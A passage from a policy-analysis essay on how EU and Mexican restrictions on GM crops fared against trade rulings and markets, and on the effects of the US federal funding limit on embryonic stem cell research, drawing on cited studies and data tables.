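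The ruling came two years after the halt ended, so it can't have caused the end. The complaint might have hastened it, but the five governments had named their condition in 1999, and the halt ended when the EU met that condition. The complainants also didn't push very hard to enforce the ruling. Canada settled in 2009 and Argentina in 2010, each in return for regular talks. The United States asked for permission to retaliate, then put the request on hold.

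Austria had banned both the import and the growing of MON810 maize. In May 2008 the Commission ordered it to allow imports for food and feed, and Austria complied. But when the Commission tried to make Austria and Hungary allow planting as well, the other governments voted the proposal down by a large majority in March 2009.

### Opting out

A 2015 directive gave national planting bans a firmer legal basis. Governments had been defending the bans as safety measures, which was difficult because the EU's own food safety authority kept finding the maize safe. The directive let governments prohibit cultivation for other reasons, such as land use, farm policy or keeping GM material out of other products. In the first few months, governments could also simply ask a company to exclude their territory from its approval, and the companies did not object.

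Seventeen countries opted out entirely. Belgium opted out for Wallonia, and Britain for Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual*, a US Department of Agriculture report on Spain (Guerrero, 2025), lists nine countries that did not opt out at all: the Czech Republic, Estonia, Finland, Ireland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain and Sweden. Only Spain and Portugal still grow any GM crop, and MON810 is the only one they may grow.

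| Year | Hectares of MON810 | Area counted |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | just over 75,000 | Spain |
| 2013 | 138,543 | Spain |
| 2016 | 136,338 | Spain, Portugal, Czech Republic, Slovakia |
| 2023 | 48,225 | Whole EU |
| 2024 | 70,317 | Whole EU (Spain 69,411, Portugal 906) |
| 2025 | almost 70,000 (estimate) | Spain |

The Spanish figures for 2007 and 2013 come from Spain's agriculture ministry, as reported by ISAAA, an organisation that promotes GM crops, in *Area under GM Maize in Spain Increased by 40 Percent in 2007* (2007) and *GM Maize Area in Spain Increases by 20%* (2013). The 2016 figure comes from Noisette's *Europe* (2022), those for 2023 and 2024 from the French health and safety agency Anses, and the last from Guerrero. She puts Portugal's share of the total at 5%, but it was just over 1% according to the Anses figures.

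Farmers worldwide planted a record 216 million hectares of GM crops in 2025, according to AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data*. About one in every 3,000 of those hectares was in the EU.

### Why farmers complied

At least in France, the ban itself was part of the reason farmers stopped planting GM maize. ISAAA reported that the French area of GM maize quadrupled in 2007, when the crop was legal. The government banned it early in 2008, and planting stopped. French farmers had the seed and wanted more of it, so the ban passes the "but-for" test that Meyer proposed.

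Farmers in the Czech Republic and Slovakia stopped planting MON810 after 2016, even though neither country had opted out. They could still grow the crop legally, so it can't have been worth much to them.

MON810 is useful mainly where the corn borer is common, as Spain shows. Farmers there have been free to plant it since 1998, and on average three-quarters of it grows in the Ebro valley in the north-east, where the borer is endemic. Farmers elsewhere in Spain have little reason to pay extra for the seed. Guerrero calls the maize obsolete and thinks only new traits would interest farmers outside the borer's range. Indian cotton growers gain enough from illegal seed to ignore a small risk of being caught, but most European maize growers would gain close to nothing, so almost any risk of trouble is enough to deter them.

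Maize is also hard to smuggle in the way Brazilians smuggled soybeans, because the seed is hybrid and a smuggler would need a new supply every spring from companies that have a legal business to protect. Growers in south-west France live next to regions of Spain where the seed is sold openly, much as Rio Grande do Sul borders Argentina, but no smuggling on the Brazilian scale has come to light.

Romania is a harder test, because its farmers grew the same soybean as Brazil's. In 2006 they were legally growing more than 100,000 hectares of Roundup Ready soybeans, but they had to stop when Romania joined the EU in January 2007. They could have saved seed and kept planting it. Within two years the national soybean area had fallen by more than half, which suggests that most of them gave up soybeans rather than growing the banned ones in secret. EU membership also brought them annual payments for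 their land, which they would not have wanted to risk.

Most European farmers claim these subsidies on every hectare, and to get them they must declare each year what they are growing on each parcel. Officials check the claims with field visits and satellite images. EU law also requires governments to keep registers of where GM crops grow, and Spain's agriculture ministry (MAPA) sets out a programme of official inspections for 2026–2030 in its *Programa Nacional de Control Oficial de la Liberación Voluntaria* (2026). An inspector looking for illegal maize can therefore start from a map of the maize fields and a list of who farms them. The records don't show which genes a plant carries, so identifying illegal maize still requires a leaf test.

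Some governments made even legal planting risky. Under German law, a GM grower whose pollen reaches a neighbour's crop must compensate the neighbour for lost sales, even if the grower followed every rule. If several GM growers might be the source, the neighbour can claim from any of them. Germany also publishes the location of every GM field, which helped protesters find them. Spain has no comparable rules on growing GM and ordinary maize side by side, and it grows nearly all of the EU's GM maize. This is consistent with liability deterring planting, but Spain also has the worst corn borer infestations, and I can't separate the two effects using one country.

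The strongest pressure came from buyers. British supermarkets began removing GM ingredients from their own-brand food in 1998 and 1999, and chains on the continent followed. Since 2004 EU law has required a label on any food made from a GM crop, even if the product, like refined oil, contains no detectable altered DNA. Guerrero reports that most food manufacturers in Spain have dropped GM ingredients to avoid the label, though Spanish shoppers worry more about pesticide residues than about GM ingredients. Farmers can sell GM maize to feed mills but not to most food manufacturers. A buyer can enforce this without going to court, by testing a load on delivery and rejecting it.

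Plant breeders, farmers and food companies suing to keep strict rules on genetic engineering say that consumers and the market kept GM crops out of Europe's fields, according to GMWatch's *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation*. Their view carries some weight because they oppose GM crops and have good reason to credit the law.

### GM feed

The buyers' refusal does not extend to animal feed. Meat, milk and eggs from animals given GM feed need no GM label, so shoppers can't tell which products these are and supermarkets have less to fear. The EU imports about 30 million tonnes of soybeans and soybean meal a year, mainly from countries where most of the crop is GM. It also imported 18.79 million tonnes of maize in 2024–25, according to S&P Global (2026). Ukraine, which has not approved GM varieties, supplied the most maize, followed by Brazil,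 where most maize is GM.

Every GM variety needs EU approval before anyone can import it. National governments usually fail to reach a majority for or against, and the Commission then approves the variety itself. It was still doing so in 2026, when it renewed permission for a maize that tolerates two weedkillers, according to a notice in the Biosafety Clearing-House, a UN database. Since the halt ended, it has used this power only once to approve a new GM crop for growing in the EU, the Amflora potato in 2010.

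The EU has relaxed its import rules when they threatened the supply of feed. Until 2011 it turned away cargoes containing any trace of a GM variety it had not approved. Franke and colleagues warned that, because exporters can't keep every stray kernel out of a ship, this rule could disrupt the soy trade with Brazil, at a severe cost to European livestock farmers. In 2011 the EU began to tolerate traces of up to 0.1% in feed if an application to approve the variety was under way. In 2015 the Commission proposed letting countries opt out of GM food and feed, as they could with planting. The European Parliament rejected the idea by a wide margin, partly because nobody could explain how it would work without border checks inside the single market.

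### What moved abroad

Much of the GM crop that Europe uses is grown in South America. At about three tonnes a hectare, the 30 million tonnes of soy that Europe imports takes some ten million hectares, most of them sown with GM seed. That is more than a hundred times the area of GM maize in Spain. Europe would have imported much of this soy even without the ban, because it has never grown enough protein for its animals. But the ban reduced Europe's use of GM crops far less than it reduced the growing of them there.

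Some research also moved out of the EU. The number of field trials that companies and institutes notified to EU authorities fell by about three-quarters between 1998 and the early 2000s. In 2012 BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business from Limburgerhof in Germany to North Carolina. It closed research sites in Germany and Sweden and cut about 140 jobs in Europe, but kept laboratories in Berlin and Ghent. Monsanto said in 2013 that it would stop seeking approval to plant new GM crops in the EU, which it called "effectively a conventional seed market".

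Field trials have not recovered. Guerrero lists three organisations that gave notice of open-field trials in Spain in 2025: the University of Lleida (rice), the American company Inari (soybeans) and the Flemish research institute VIB (maize). She expects no new Spanish GM crop to reach the market within five years. An approval can take more than ten years and cost up to €10 million, according to Food Online's *The European Parliament Approves The New Legislation On New Genomic Techniques (NGTs)* (2026). A company that expects governments to opt out and shops to refuse the product has little reason to seek approval.

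### Gene editing and a narrower definition

In 2026 the EU kept its GM restrictions but narrowed them by writing a separate law for gene-edited plants. The Swiss government also wants a separate law for these plants.

For decades, breeders have treated seeds with radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations, and the EU's 2001 GM law exempts the resulting plants. Gene editing instead makes a chosen change at a specific place in the DNA, often without adding anything from another species. In July 2018, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exemption did not cover mutation techniques that had appeared, or mostly developed, since the law was adopted. Gene-edited plants therefore had to go through the full GM procedure even if only one letter of their DNA had been changed, while plants with thousands of random mutations from radiation remained exempt.

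The new regulation reverses much of that. The Parliament and the member states adopted it on 17 June 2026 and it entered into force on 16 July, but it will apply only from 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission. Until then gene-edited plants remain under the old rules, so as of December 2026 European farmers can't plant anything they couldn't plant before. The Commission also has to write the detailed procedures, and began collecting comments on them in August.

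From 2028 the EU will treat an edited plant like an ordinary one if the same plant could have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. The *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) sets numerical limits for this. Each edit may replace or insert up to 20 letters of DNA, or delete any number, with no more than three such edits in the protein-coding part of a gene. Breeders may also insert longer stretches from plants that could be crossed with the crop, provided they don't break up an existing gene. A plant may carry at most 20 changes for each copy of its basic set of chromosomes, so the limit is 40 for maize, which has two copies, and 120 for bread wheat, which has six.

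Plants with genes from species they could not be crossed with, such as MON810 and Roundup Ready soybeans, stay under the old law. So do plants edited to tolerate weedkiller or to produce a known insecticide, however small the edit. Brazilian and Indian farmers broke the law to get these two traits. Governments may still forbid the planting of edited crops that fail the test, but can no longer forbid the planting of those that pass.

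The EU changed the old rule partly because nobody could enforce it. If an edited plant has the same DNA sequence as one a breeder could have produced by crossing, no laboratory test can tell them apart. The regulation's preamble gives this as one reason the GM law was hard to apply to edited plants. It also cites the hope of hardier crops and the evidence on safety. England already had a 2023 law that treats such plants similarly, as Defra's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026) points out.

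The change will also make it harder for buyers to refuse edited crops. Bags of edited seed must carry a label and a public database will list the varieties, but food made from qualifying plants needs no GM label. Organic farmers are not allowed to use these plants. A supermarket that wants to avoid them will have to trace its supplies back to the seed, and it won't be able to detect cheating by testing the food.

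Opponents and supporters of the regulation disagree about whether it severely weakens the old restrictions. Inf'OGM, a French group critical of GM crops, argues that the legal definition of a GM organism is unchanged but that most of the new plants escape the rules attached to it. But the restrictions that Europeans demanded in the 1990s concerned genes from other species, and those restrictions are intact. GMWatch, a British group that campaigns against GM crops, concedes in *Review 606* that the industry has not managed to roll them back. By the definition of durability used here, the EU's restriction has lasted for the crops that prompted it but will narrow in 2028.

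Courts could still strike the regulation down. Slovakia has asked the Court of Justice to do so, and a group led by a German organic seed breeder has brought its own case, according to GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*. Slovakia did not opt out in 2015, and its farmers grew GM maize until 2016, so its objection is fairly recent.

### Mexico's maize

Maize originated in Mexico, and many Mexican farmers still grow native varieties from seed they save and swap. Wind carries maize pollen from field to field, so a GM plant can pass its added gene to native maize nearby. The planting ban therefore has the purpose of protecting native maize, which has little to do with food safety.

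Mexico restricted planting long before it restricted imports. In 2012 seed companies applied to grow GM maize commercially in the northern states of Sinaloa and Tamaulipas, where large farms wanted it. In 2013 a judge suspended all planting permits while a lawsuit by farmers, scientists and activists went ahead.

President Andrés Manuel López Obrador went further at the end of 2020, with a decree to phase GM maize out of Mexican diets by 2024. Farm Policy News dates the dispute with the United States from that decree. In February 2023 he replaced it with one that banned GM maize in dough and tortillas immediately and told government agencies to phase it out gradually in animal feed and other products, according to JURIST's *Trade dispute panel finds Mexico import restrictions on US genetically modified corn* (2024). The tortilla ban affected little trade, because Mexicans make tortillas mainly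 from white maize, which the country grows for itself. The phase-out in feed threatened far more trade. Mexico is the largest foreign market for American maize and bought $5.6 billion worth in 2024, according to Western Ag Network's *Mexico Repeals Ban on US Biotech Corn Imports Following USMCA Dispute Loss* (2025).

The United States challenged the decree in August 2023 under the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement, a trade treaty. On 20 December 2024 the panel ruled for the United States. One reason was that Mexico had not based the measures on relevant international standards, according to *Mexico Bans the Cultivation of Genetically Modified Corn*, a summary by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond. The Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, says the panel also found too little scientific evidence for the measures. Mexico disagreed but revoked both measures on 5 February 2025.

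Mexico complied days after President Trump had threatened a 25% tariff on all Mexican goods, as Agri-Pulse noted, so it is harder to credit the ruling alone. But President Claudia Sheinbaum had already said that she would comply, and the panel had given Mexico 45 days to do so, so the timing would have been much the same without the threat.

Mexico kept the rest of the decree. According to Wise, in *Mexico’s enacts constitutional ban on cultivation of GM corn*, this included the ban on planting, the phase-out of glyphosate and a system for tracking GM maize imports. The government stressed that the ruling covered only imports. In January, Sheinbaum sent Congress a constitutional amendment against planting, which took effect in March 2025. The amendment is much harder to undo than a decree, because repealing it would take two-thirds of Congress and a majority of the state legislatures.

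The amendment covers crops made with techniques that "overcome the natural barriers of reproduction or recombination", as quoted by Inter Press Service, which says this will cover some of the newer engineered seeds. It may not cover all of them, because an edit that only deletes a few letters of DNA arguably crosses no natural barrier. Mexico could therefore end up drawing the line close to where the EU has drawn it. Early drafts also restricted eating GM maize, but the final text doesn't, and Inter Press Service attributes this to the trade ruling.

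Importing GM maize makes a planting ban harder to maintain, because people can plant the kernels. In 2001 David Quist and Ignacio Chapela, two biologists at Berkeley, reported finding added genes in native maize in Oaxaca, where nobody had permission to plant GM maize. Other scientists criticized their methods, and later surveys have disagreed about how common such genes are. The most likely source was imported grain that villagers had sown without knowing it was GM. Farmers can unintentionally break even a well-designed and widely supported planting ban in this way.

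### Do trade rulings spare planting bans?

In both places import limits gave way after a trade complaint and planting bans survived.

| Restriction | What the trade panel decided | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| EU halt on approvals | Caused undue delay (2006) | Ended in 2004; import approvals resumed, but planting approvals hardly did |
| Austria's ban on importing MON810 | No proper risk assessment (2006) | Lifted in 2008 |
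| Austria's ban on growing MON810 | No proper risk assessment (2006) | Kept; Austria opted out in 2015 |
| Mexico's limits on GM maize in food and feed | Broke the trade treaty (2024) | Revoked in February 2025 |
| Mexico's ban on planting GM maize | Did not rule on it | Written into the constitution in March 2025 |

The WTO panel ruled against Austria's planting ban on the same grounds as its import ban, so the law alone doesn't explain why the planting ban survived. It survived because other EU governments protected it and the complainants didn't care enough to press for its removal. American farmers lose sales when Mexico or Austria turns away their grain, but they lose nothing, and may even sell more, when Mexican farmers can't plant GM maize. Only the seed companies lose from a planting ban, and Monsanto had decided by 2013 that Europe wasn't worth the effort.

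Livestock farmers also oppose import limits because they need cheap feed, and they would have fought a real ban on GM soy even without the WTO. Switzerland also bans planting but allows GM feed, and no trade panel made it do so. The rulings may therefore have sped up a policy that governments tend to adopt anyway.

Two disputes are a small sample, and these aren't fully independent because the same Swiss trade specialist chaired both panels, according to the World Trade Institute's *WTI Fellow Christian Häberli chairs USMCA Panel Ruling against Mexico* (2025). India's limits on GM imports, which American negotiators are now trying to loosen, could provide a third case.

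Trade rulings also can't make private companies buy GM products, because treaties bind governments. The United States could sue the EU over its approvals, but not a supermarket chain over what it stocks. Labelled GM food has been legal to sell in the EU since before the WTO ruling, but European shops still carry very little of it.

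## The US limit on funding embryonic stem cell research

The American limit on embryonic stem cell research bound only scientists who wanted federal money, whereas the European and Mexican planting bans bind every farmer in each country. In 2001, President George W. Bush refused federal money for deriving new stem cell lines and for research on any line derived after his announcement, but he did not prohibit either. People still confuse the limit with a ban. *Stem Cells and Public Policy* (2006), for example, wrongly says that he permitted research on existing lines but prohibited deriving new ones.

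The funding limit was still a serious obstacle, because the federal government was paying for 63% of American academic research and development (Levine 2008, *Identifying Under- and Overperforming Countries*).

### From Dickey-Wicker to the 2001 policy

Congress limited federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research before anyone had grown the cells. In January 1996 it first attached the Dickey-Wicker Amendment to a spending bill. The amendment, which Congress renews each year, denies federal money to research that creates human embryos and to research in which they "are destroyed".

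James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin announced the first human embryonic stem cell lines in November 1998, after doing the work with money from Geron, a biotechnology company. Two months later Harriet Rabb, the health department's chief lawyer, advised that Dickey-Wicker did not cover research on cells already taken from an embryo. She reasoned that the cells were not themselves an embryo, so the government could fund research on them as long as somebody else had paid for destroying the embryo. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which distributes most federal money for medical research, therefore issued guidelines in August 2000 and invited applications. It planned to review them in March 2001, but Bush took office in January and put them on hold.

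On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that federal money could support research on lines that already existed but not on any made later. With this cut-off, federal grants would give nobody a reason to destroy another embryo. Opponents of the research were dismayed that the government would fund it at all, and scientists by the cut-off. Bush's policy produced the first federal grants for this work, as the Clinton administration had invited applications but never awarded money. Furman and colleagues put federal spending on human embryonic stem cells at about $24 million in 2005 and $88 million in 2008. Scientists therefore had more federal money than before, but on worse terms than they had expected in 2000.

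Of the 78 eligible lines NIH had approved, only 21 proved fit for research and scientists regularly used just four, according to a count cited in Moon and Cho's *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields* (2014). Laboratories had grown most of the early lines on a layer of mouse cells, which contaminated them and made them poor candidates for treating patients.

Congress tried twice to remove the cut-off date. In 2006 both chambers passed a bill to fund research on lines from leftover fertility-clinic embryos, regardless of when scientists had derived the lines. Bush vetoed it on 19 July, the first veto of his presidency, and the House fell short of the two-thirds it needed to override him. Congress passed a similar bill in 2007. The New Atlantis' *The Stem Cell Debates* recounts how, during the Senate debate that April, one senator after another described the illnesses of relatives,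 constituents or themselves. Bush vetoed that bill as well. For its last few years, the policy survived because Bush supported it, even though a majority of Congress opposed it, and it ended seven weeks after he left office.

### Repeal and a lawsuit

President Barack Obama revoked the policy by executive order on 9 March 2009. NIH's *Draft National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Human Stem Cell Research* (2009) allowed federal funding for research on stem cell lines from embryos that fertility patients had created to have children and had consented to donate. The draft still excluded embryos that scientists had created for research, including cloned ones, as reported in Scientific American's *NIH issues new stem cell research guidelines*.

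Obama could not repeal the Dickey-Wicker amendment, so NIH still could not pay scientists to derive embryonic stem cell lines. They had to derive the lines with other money and then apply for federal grants to study them. In December 2009 NIH approved the first 13 lines under the new rules, all from laboratories in Boston and New York. Private money had kept derivation going during the Bush years, and federal grants could now support research on the resulting lines.

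Two scientists who worked with adult stem cells, James Sherley and Theresa Deisher, sued to stop the new funding. They argued that it violated Dickey-Wicker and that they would face more competition for grants. On 23 August 2010 a federal judge, Royce Lamberth, halted the funding. He reasoned that nobody can study embryonic stem cells unless somebody first destroys an embryo, so both steps were part of the same research. That reasoning would have made Bush's grants illegal too. An appeals court suspended the order 17 days later and overturned it in April 2011 by two votes to one, partly because Dickey-Wicker's phrase "are destroyed" is in the present tense and so need not cover embryos destroyed in the past. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2013.

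The wording of Dickey-Wicker stayed the same throughout, while what federal money could pay for changed repeatedly.

| Date | Decision | Lines that federal grants could support |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | Congress passes Dickey-Wicker | None existed |
| August 2000 | NIH under Clinton issues guidelines | Privately derived lines, but NIH awarded no grants |
| August 2001 | Bush sets a cut-off date | Lines that already existed, 21 of them usable |
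| March 2009 | Obama revokes the cut-off | Lines from donated leftover embryos, 503 by 2026 |
| January 2026 | NIH under Trump stops reviewing new lines | The same 503 |

Dickey-Wicker has outlasted every presidential policy even though it expires every year. It is part of a budget that Congress must pass anyway, and its opponents would have to start a fight to remove it. Rabb's interpretation also gave scientists less reason to want that fight, because it let federal money pay for nearly everything except derivation, which laboratories could fund from other sources.

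### Private donors and duplicate laboratories

Nobody kept a full account of private spending on embryonic stem cell research, but Furman and colleagues think it roughly matched federal spending in the years after 2001. Geron continued to fund Thomson's research. Harvard set up a stem cell institute in 2004, and by 2006 donors had given it about $50 million. Several other universities and research hospitals, including Stanford, Cornell and Johns Hopkins, received private pledges of more than $10 million each.

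Scientists with both federal and private grants had to do their work on the newer lines in a separate laboratory, with its own equipment and staff, so that no federal money supported it even indirectly. Several Harvard professors ran two laboratories for this reason. The arrangement was legal but expensive, and it took years to set up. Harvard's institute gave out about $1.8 million in research grants in 2005, compared with $15.6 million in 2009. Universities without rich donors could not easily do the same.

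### State money

California made the largest attempt to replace the missing federal money. In November 2004 its voters approved Proposition 71, which let the state borrow $3 billion for stem cell research over about ten years. Lawsuits held up the main bond sales until 2007. New Jersey was the first state to award research grants, in December 2005, and Connecticut, Illinois, Maryland, Massachusetts, New York and Wisconsin also set up programmes. A few states restricted the research instead, including Louisiana, which banned all use of embryos in research, but little of this research took place in those states.

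According to figures cited by Vakili and colleagues, the states provided $250 million in 2007, nearly three times what NIH spent on human embryonic stem cells the following year. Furman and colleagues caution that only a limited part of the money states had approved had reached laboratories by then.

To test whether state funding affected research output, Vakili and colleagues divided the states into those that began funding in 2005–06, those that began in 2007–08, and those that never did. Publications followed similar trends in all three groups until about 2007. Output then rose sharply in the early-funding states and fell in the states without programmes, while the later group fell behind until its own funding began. California and Massachusetts ended up with 42% of American papers in the field. The strong universities those two states already had would not explain why the groups diverged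 only once the grants began.

California's money also worried scientists abroad. *Follow the Money* reports that Alan Trounson, who ran a research institute in Australia, said in 2005 that the money would draw talent away from his country. In 2008 he moved to California to run the agency that Proposition 71 had created.

### Working with foreign laboratories

American scientists could also collaborate with colleagues in countries that funded work on newer lines. Moon and Cho found that 41% of American papers on human embryonic stem cells between 1998 and 2008 had foreign co-authors, compared with 23% of American papers on RNA interference. Most of these researchers use RNA interference, a gene-silencing field, for comparison because it was unrestricted. Among papers on deriving new lines, 70% had foreign co-authors.

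Moon and Cho's own figures cast doubt on their conclusion that the policy pushed Americans to collaborate. Ten of the 14 American papers from 1998 to 2001 already had foreign co-authors, and the proportion fell to about 40% afterwards. The field was international from the start, and Thomson's 1998 paper had an Israeli co-author.

American scientists' choice of collaborators is better evidence. Vakili and colleagues found that between 2002 and 2010, American embryonic stem cell researchers worked with scientists in countries with flexible rules 3.9 times as often as with scientists in countries with restrictive rules. In the comparison fields, the ratio was 1.5. Japan was one of the Americans' top two partners in those fields but ranked ninth in embryonic stem cell research.

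Some of the work moved abroad without any American involvement. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews in China, India and Brazil in which several people said that American reluctance gave their countries a chance to stand out in the field. Roger Pedersen, one of the few Americans already trying to derive stem cell lines, left San Francisco for Cambridge, England, in 2001.

### How much research the United States lost

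Furman and colleagues estimated the loss by tracking citations. They started with 16 core papers on human embryonic stem cells, taken from a review that NIH published shortly before Bush's announcement. For each year up to 2007, they counted the papers that cited these, reasoning that anyone building on the early work would have to cite at least one. They did the same for 51 core papers on RNA interference, a field that American scientists had also pioneered in 1998 but that Bush's policy did not affect. They sorted the citing papers by whether the corresponding author worked in the United States.

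A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the comparison works. Suppose American and foreign scientists start out publishing equal numbers of papers in both fields. A few years later, Americans publish 80 papers on RNA interference for every 100 from abroad, because science is growing faster elsewhere. Without the policy, we would expect the same ratio in stem cell research. If Americans publish only 48 stem cell papers for every 100 from abroad, their output is 48/80, or 60%, of the expected level, a loss of 40%. The full model also allows for the age of each core paper and for some papers attracting more citations than others.

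American output was 51% below the expected level in 2001, 59% below in 2002–03 and 29% below in 2004–07. By 2007 the gap was no longer statistically significant. The average loss was 33% at the top 25 universities and 46% at other institutions. The top universities recovered almost completely after 2003, when Harvard and others were raising private money, while the rest recovered only partly. State grants can't have started the recovery, because almost none had arrived by 2004.

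The drop in 2001 is hard to attribute to Bush's policy, because he announced it in August of that year and Furman and colleagues estimate that a paper takes six months to a year from the start of a project to publication. They attribute the drop to uncertainty after the election, when NIH stopped reviewing applications. No American laboratory had a federal grant for this work yet, so the pause didn't take away any existing funding, but the uncertainty may have discouraged some people from starting. Levine also found that countries with long, unresolved arguments over the rules tended to produce less than expected, whatever rules they ended up with. Alternatively, foreign laboratories may have been expanding faster in a field that only a handful of groups had entered.

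The size of the loss also depends on the comparison field. When Furman and colleagues used other stem cell research instead of RNA interference, only the 2002–03 loss remained significant. They distrust that comparison because scientists could easily switch from human embryonic cells to mouse or adult ones. But switching would have raised American output in the comparison field and made the loss look bigger. It seems more likely that the loss looked smaller because the policy discouraged stem cell research generally, or because American stem cell research was losing ground for some other reason.

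### Why the studies disagree

*An international gap in human ES cell research* (Jason Owen-Smith and Jennifer McCormick, 2006), which used a keyword search to find papers, also found a decline in the American share from 2001. But its data ended in 2004, just as the recovery was beginning. Vakili and colleagues counted papers up to 2010 and found no significant loss overall. *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* (Löser, Kobold and colleagues, 2012) likewise found a consistently high American contribution over the decade.

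Three of the studies give American shares that can be compared. Moon and Cho give figures for RNA interference only by period, so the 39% below combines their periods.

| Study | Years | US share, embryonic stem cells | US share, RNA interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levine | 1998–2006 | 36% | 47% |
| Moon and Cho | 1998–2008 | 30% | 39% |
| Vakili and colleagues | 1998–2010 | 34% | 34% |

The studies report fairly similar American shares for stem cell research but differ much more on RNA interference, where the American share is smaller in studies that cover longer periods. Moon and Cho's figures show the same trend within one study. The American share of RNA interference research fell from 47% in 1998–2001 to 34% in 2006–08 as other countries adopted the technique. A study that stops counting early therefore compares the American stem cell share with a higher benchmark than one that stops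 late.

Totals up to 2010 also give little weight to the years when the loss was greatest. Vakili and colleagues found 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells, only 42 of them from the first five years after Thomson's discovery. If the policy had prevented 15 American papers in those years, which could be a large loss for the scientists involved, adding them would raise the American share of the total by only about half a percentage point.

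Some of the disagreement comes from using different denominators. Furman and colleagues compare American output with foreign output and report a 35–40% loss. Levine compares American output with the world total, which includes the American papers, and finds that the American share is about a quarter lower in stem cells than in RNA interference. Levine's data show 0.56 American papers for every foreign one in stem cells and 0.89 in RNA interference. Measured that way, the American figure is 37% lower in stem cells, which is within the range Furman and colleagues report.

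How researchers define the field also affects the results. Levine counted every research paper that cited Thomson's, including some from neighbouring fields, and so calls his set "hESC-related" (hESC stands for human embryonic stem cell). Moon and Cho relay a suggestion by Löser's group that the United States appears to decline when researchers count citations to Thomson, but not when they count papers on deriving or using the cells. Citation counts may therefore reflect weakness in the surrounding research more than in work on the cells themselves. Levine also cautions that some American work may have moved into companies, which have less reason to publish.

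Together, the studies are evidence of a real American shortfall in the early 2000s that had mostly disappeared by 2007, two years before the repeal. In Moon and Cho's data, the American share of stem cell papers was about ten percentage points below its share of RNA interference papers in 2002–05, but less than four points below in 2006–08. The policy may not have caused the whole shortfall, because the gap was already 25 points in 1998–2001, mostly before Bush's announcement, although that figure rests on just 14 American papers.

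American output did not surge after the repeal either. DeRouen and colleagues found in *The race is on* that American authors' rate of publication slowed relative to other countries between 2008 and 2010, and fell in the last year. It was probably too soon to judge the repeal's effect, since NIH approved the first new lines only in December 2009.

### New lines and old ones

The funding limit was most likely to reduce research on deriving new lines, which federal money never paid for. Moon and Cho tested this by sorting 993 papers by subject. The American share of papers on derivation fell from 25% in 1998–2001 to 14% in 2002–05, then rose to 27% in 2006–08. Meanwhile, the American share of papers on turning the cells into specialised tissues kept rising, from 25% to 33%.

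These percentages come from very few papers. Americans published two papers on derivation in the first period, five in the second and thirty in the third. At their usual share of the field, they would have published ten or eleven in 2002–05, so the shortfall was about six papers. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in fifty. But a few misclassified papers could change the result, and Moon and Cho identified derivation papers with broad search terms such as "in vitro fertilization".

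Vakili and colleagues give the overall US shortfall in derivation as 6.12% and treat it as minor. The difference is actually 6.12 percentage points. The US produced 24% of derivation papers and 30% of all papers, so its share of derivation papers was about a fifth lower. But they correctly note that derivation accounts for less than a tenth of the papers, so even a large loss there would hardly affect the total.

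Scientists kept using the old lines long after newer ones were available, most often H1 and H9, two of Thomson's originals. *Human Embryonic Stem Cell Lines and Their Use in International Research* cites a study of 534 papers, of which 83% used H9 and 61% used H1. Many people blamed the Bush policy, which had made these lines eligible for federal money and excluded most others.

But scientists in countries without the American limit also favoured H1 and H9, and Löser's group found no direct link between a country's policy and the lines its scientists used. They suggest that early publicity, the supplier's terms and good documentation also mattered. Each new experiment adds to what is known about how a line's cells behave, so a line with a head start tends to keep it. *Power-Laws and the Use of Pluripotent Stem Cell Lines* also questions the evidence for blaming American policy. The policy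 may have strengthened the head start in the United States, since DeRouen and colleagues found that foreign laboratories used a wider range of lines. Repealing it could not erase the data scientists had already gathered on the older lines.

### Countries with legal limits

The funding limit seems to have held back research in the United States much less than legal restrictions did in other countries. In Vakili and colleagues' data, the constrained countries' share of papers on human embryonic stem cells was less than half their share in either comparison field. Even on Levine's figures, the least favourable to the United States in the table, the American share was only about a quarter lower.

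Researchers disagree about which countries were constrained. Vakili and colleagues include Japan, but Moon and Cho group it with the permissive countries. Japan allowed scientists to derive new lines, but only after a slow approval process. Excluding Japan hardly changes the result. The other nine constrained countries account for 7% of embryonic stem cell papers, compared with 15% of papers on RNA interference and 19% of papers on other stem cell research.

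The legal limits probably don't account for the whole difference. Levine found that Japan and France also produced less than expected in RNA interference, which suggests that their research systems were slow to take up new techniques in general. But while American scientists could get around the funding limit by finding a private donor, German scientists could not get around a national law that way. Germany still published about as many papers on derivation as permissive Sweden, because German scientists took part in foreign laboratories' work.

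### The 2026 pause and fetal tissue

On 23 January 2026 NIH stopped reviewing new embryonic stem cell lines for federal funding while it considered whether scientists still need the cells. The 503 lines it had already approved, more than 200 of them with mutations linked to diseases, stayed eligible. NIH (2026) justified the pause by citing falling demand. It had approved its last new line in December 2023, and its spending on these cells had been flat since 2019 while spending on iPS cells grew. Since NIH had approved no new line for two years, the pause has probably stopped very little research so far.

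A day earlier, NIH had made a much harsher cut by ending support for research that uses fetal tissue from elective abortions. The change took effect immediately (NIH, 2026) and affected dozens of studies already under way, according to HealthDay's *NIH ends funding for research using human fetal tissue* (2026). Laboratories can grow an approved cell line for decades, so they still have plenty to work on when the list is closed to new lines. They can't multiply fetal tissue in the same way, so they need a continuing supply.

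Funding for fetal tissue research has changed with each president. In June 2019 the first Trump administration ended such research by NIH's own scientists and required an ethics review of outside proposals. Yeager reports in *NIH Announces Details of Human Fetal Tissue Research Restrictions* that applicants also had to explain why no other tissue would do. In 2020 a review board with many opponents of abortion rejected nearly all the proposals it considered, although scientific reviewers had already approved them. The Biden administration lifted the restrictions in 2021, and the second Trump administration restricted the research more than the first had.

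NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, cited the falling number of fetal tissue projects as one reason for the 2026 cut. A researcher told Scientific American that the number had fallen because of earlier restrictions. If so, those restrictions helped create the low demand that Bhattacharya cited. That argument is weaker for embryonic stem cells, because federal grants could support work on new lines for more than a decade before interest in them faded.

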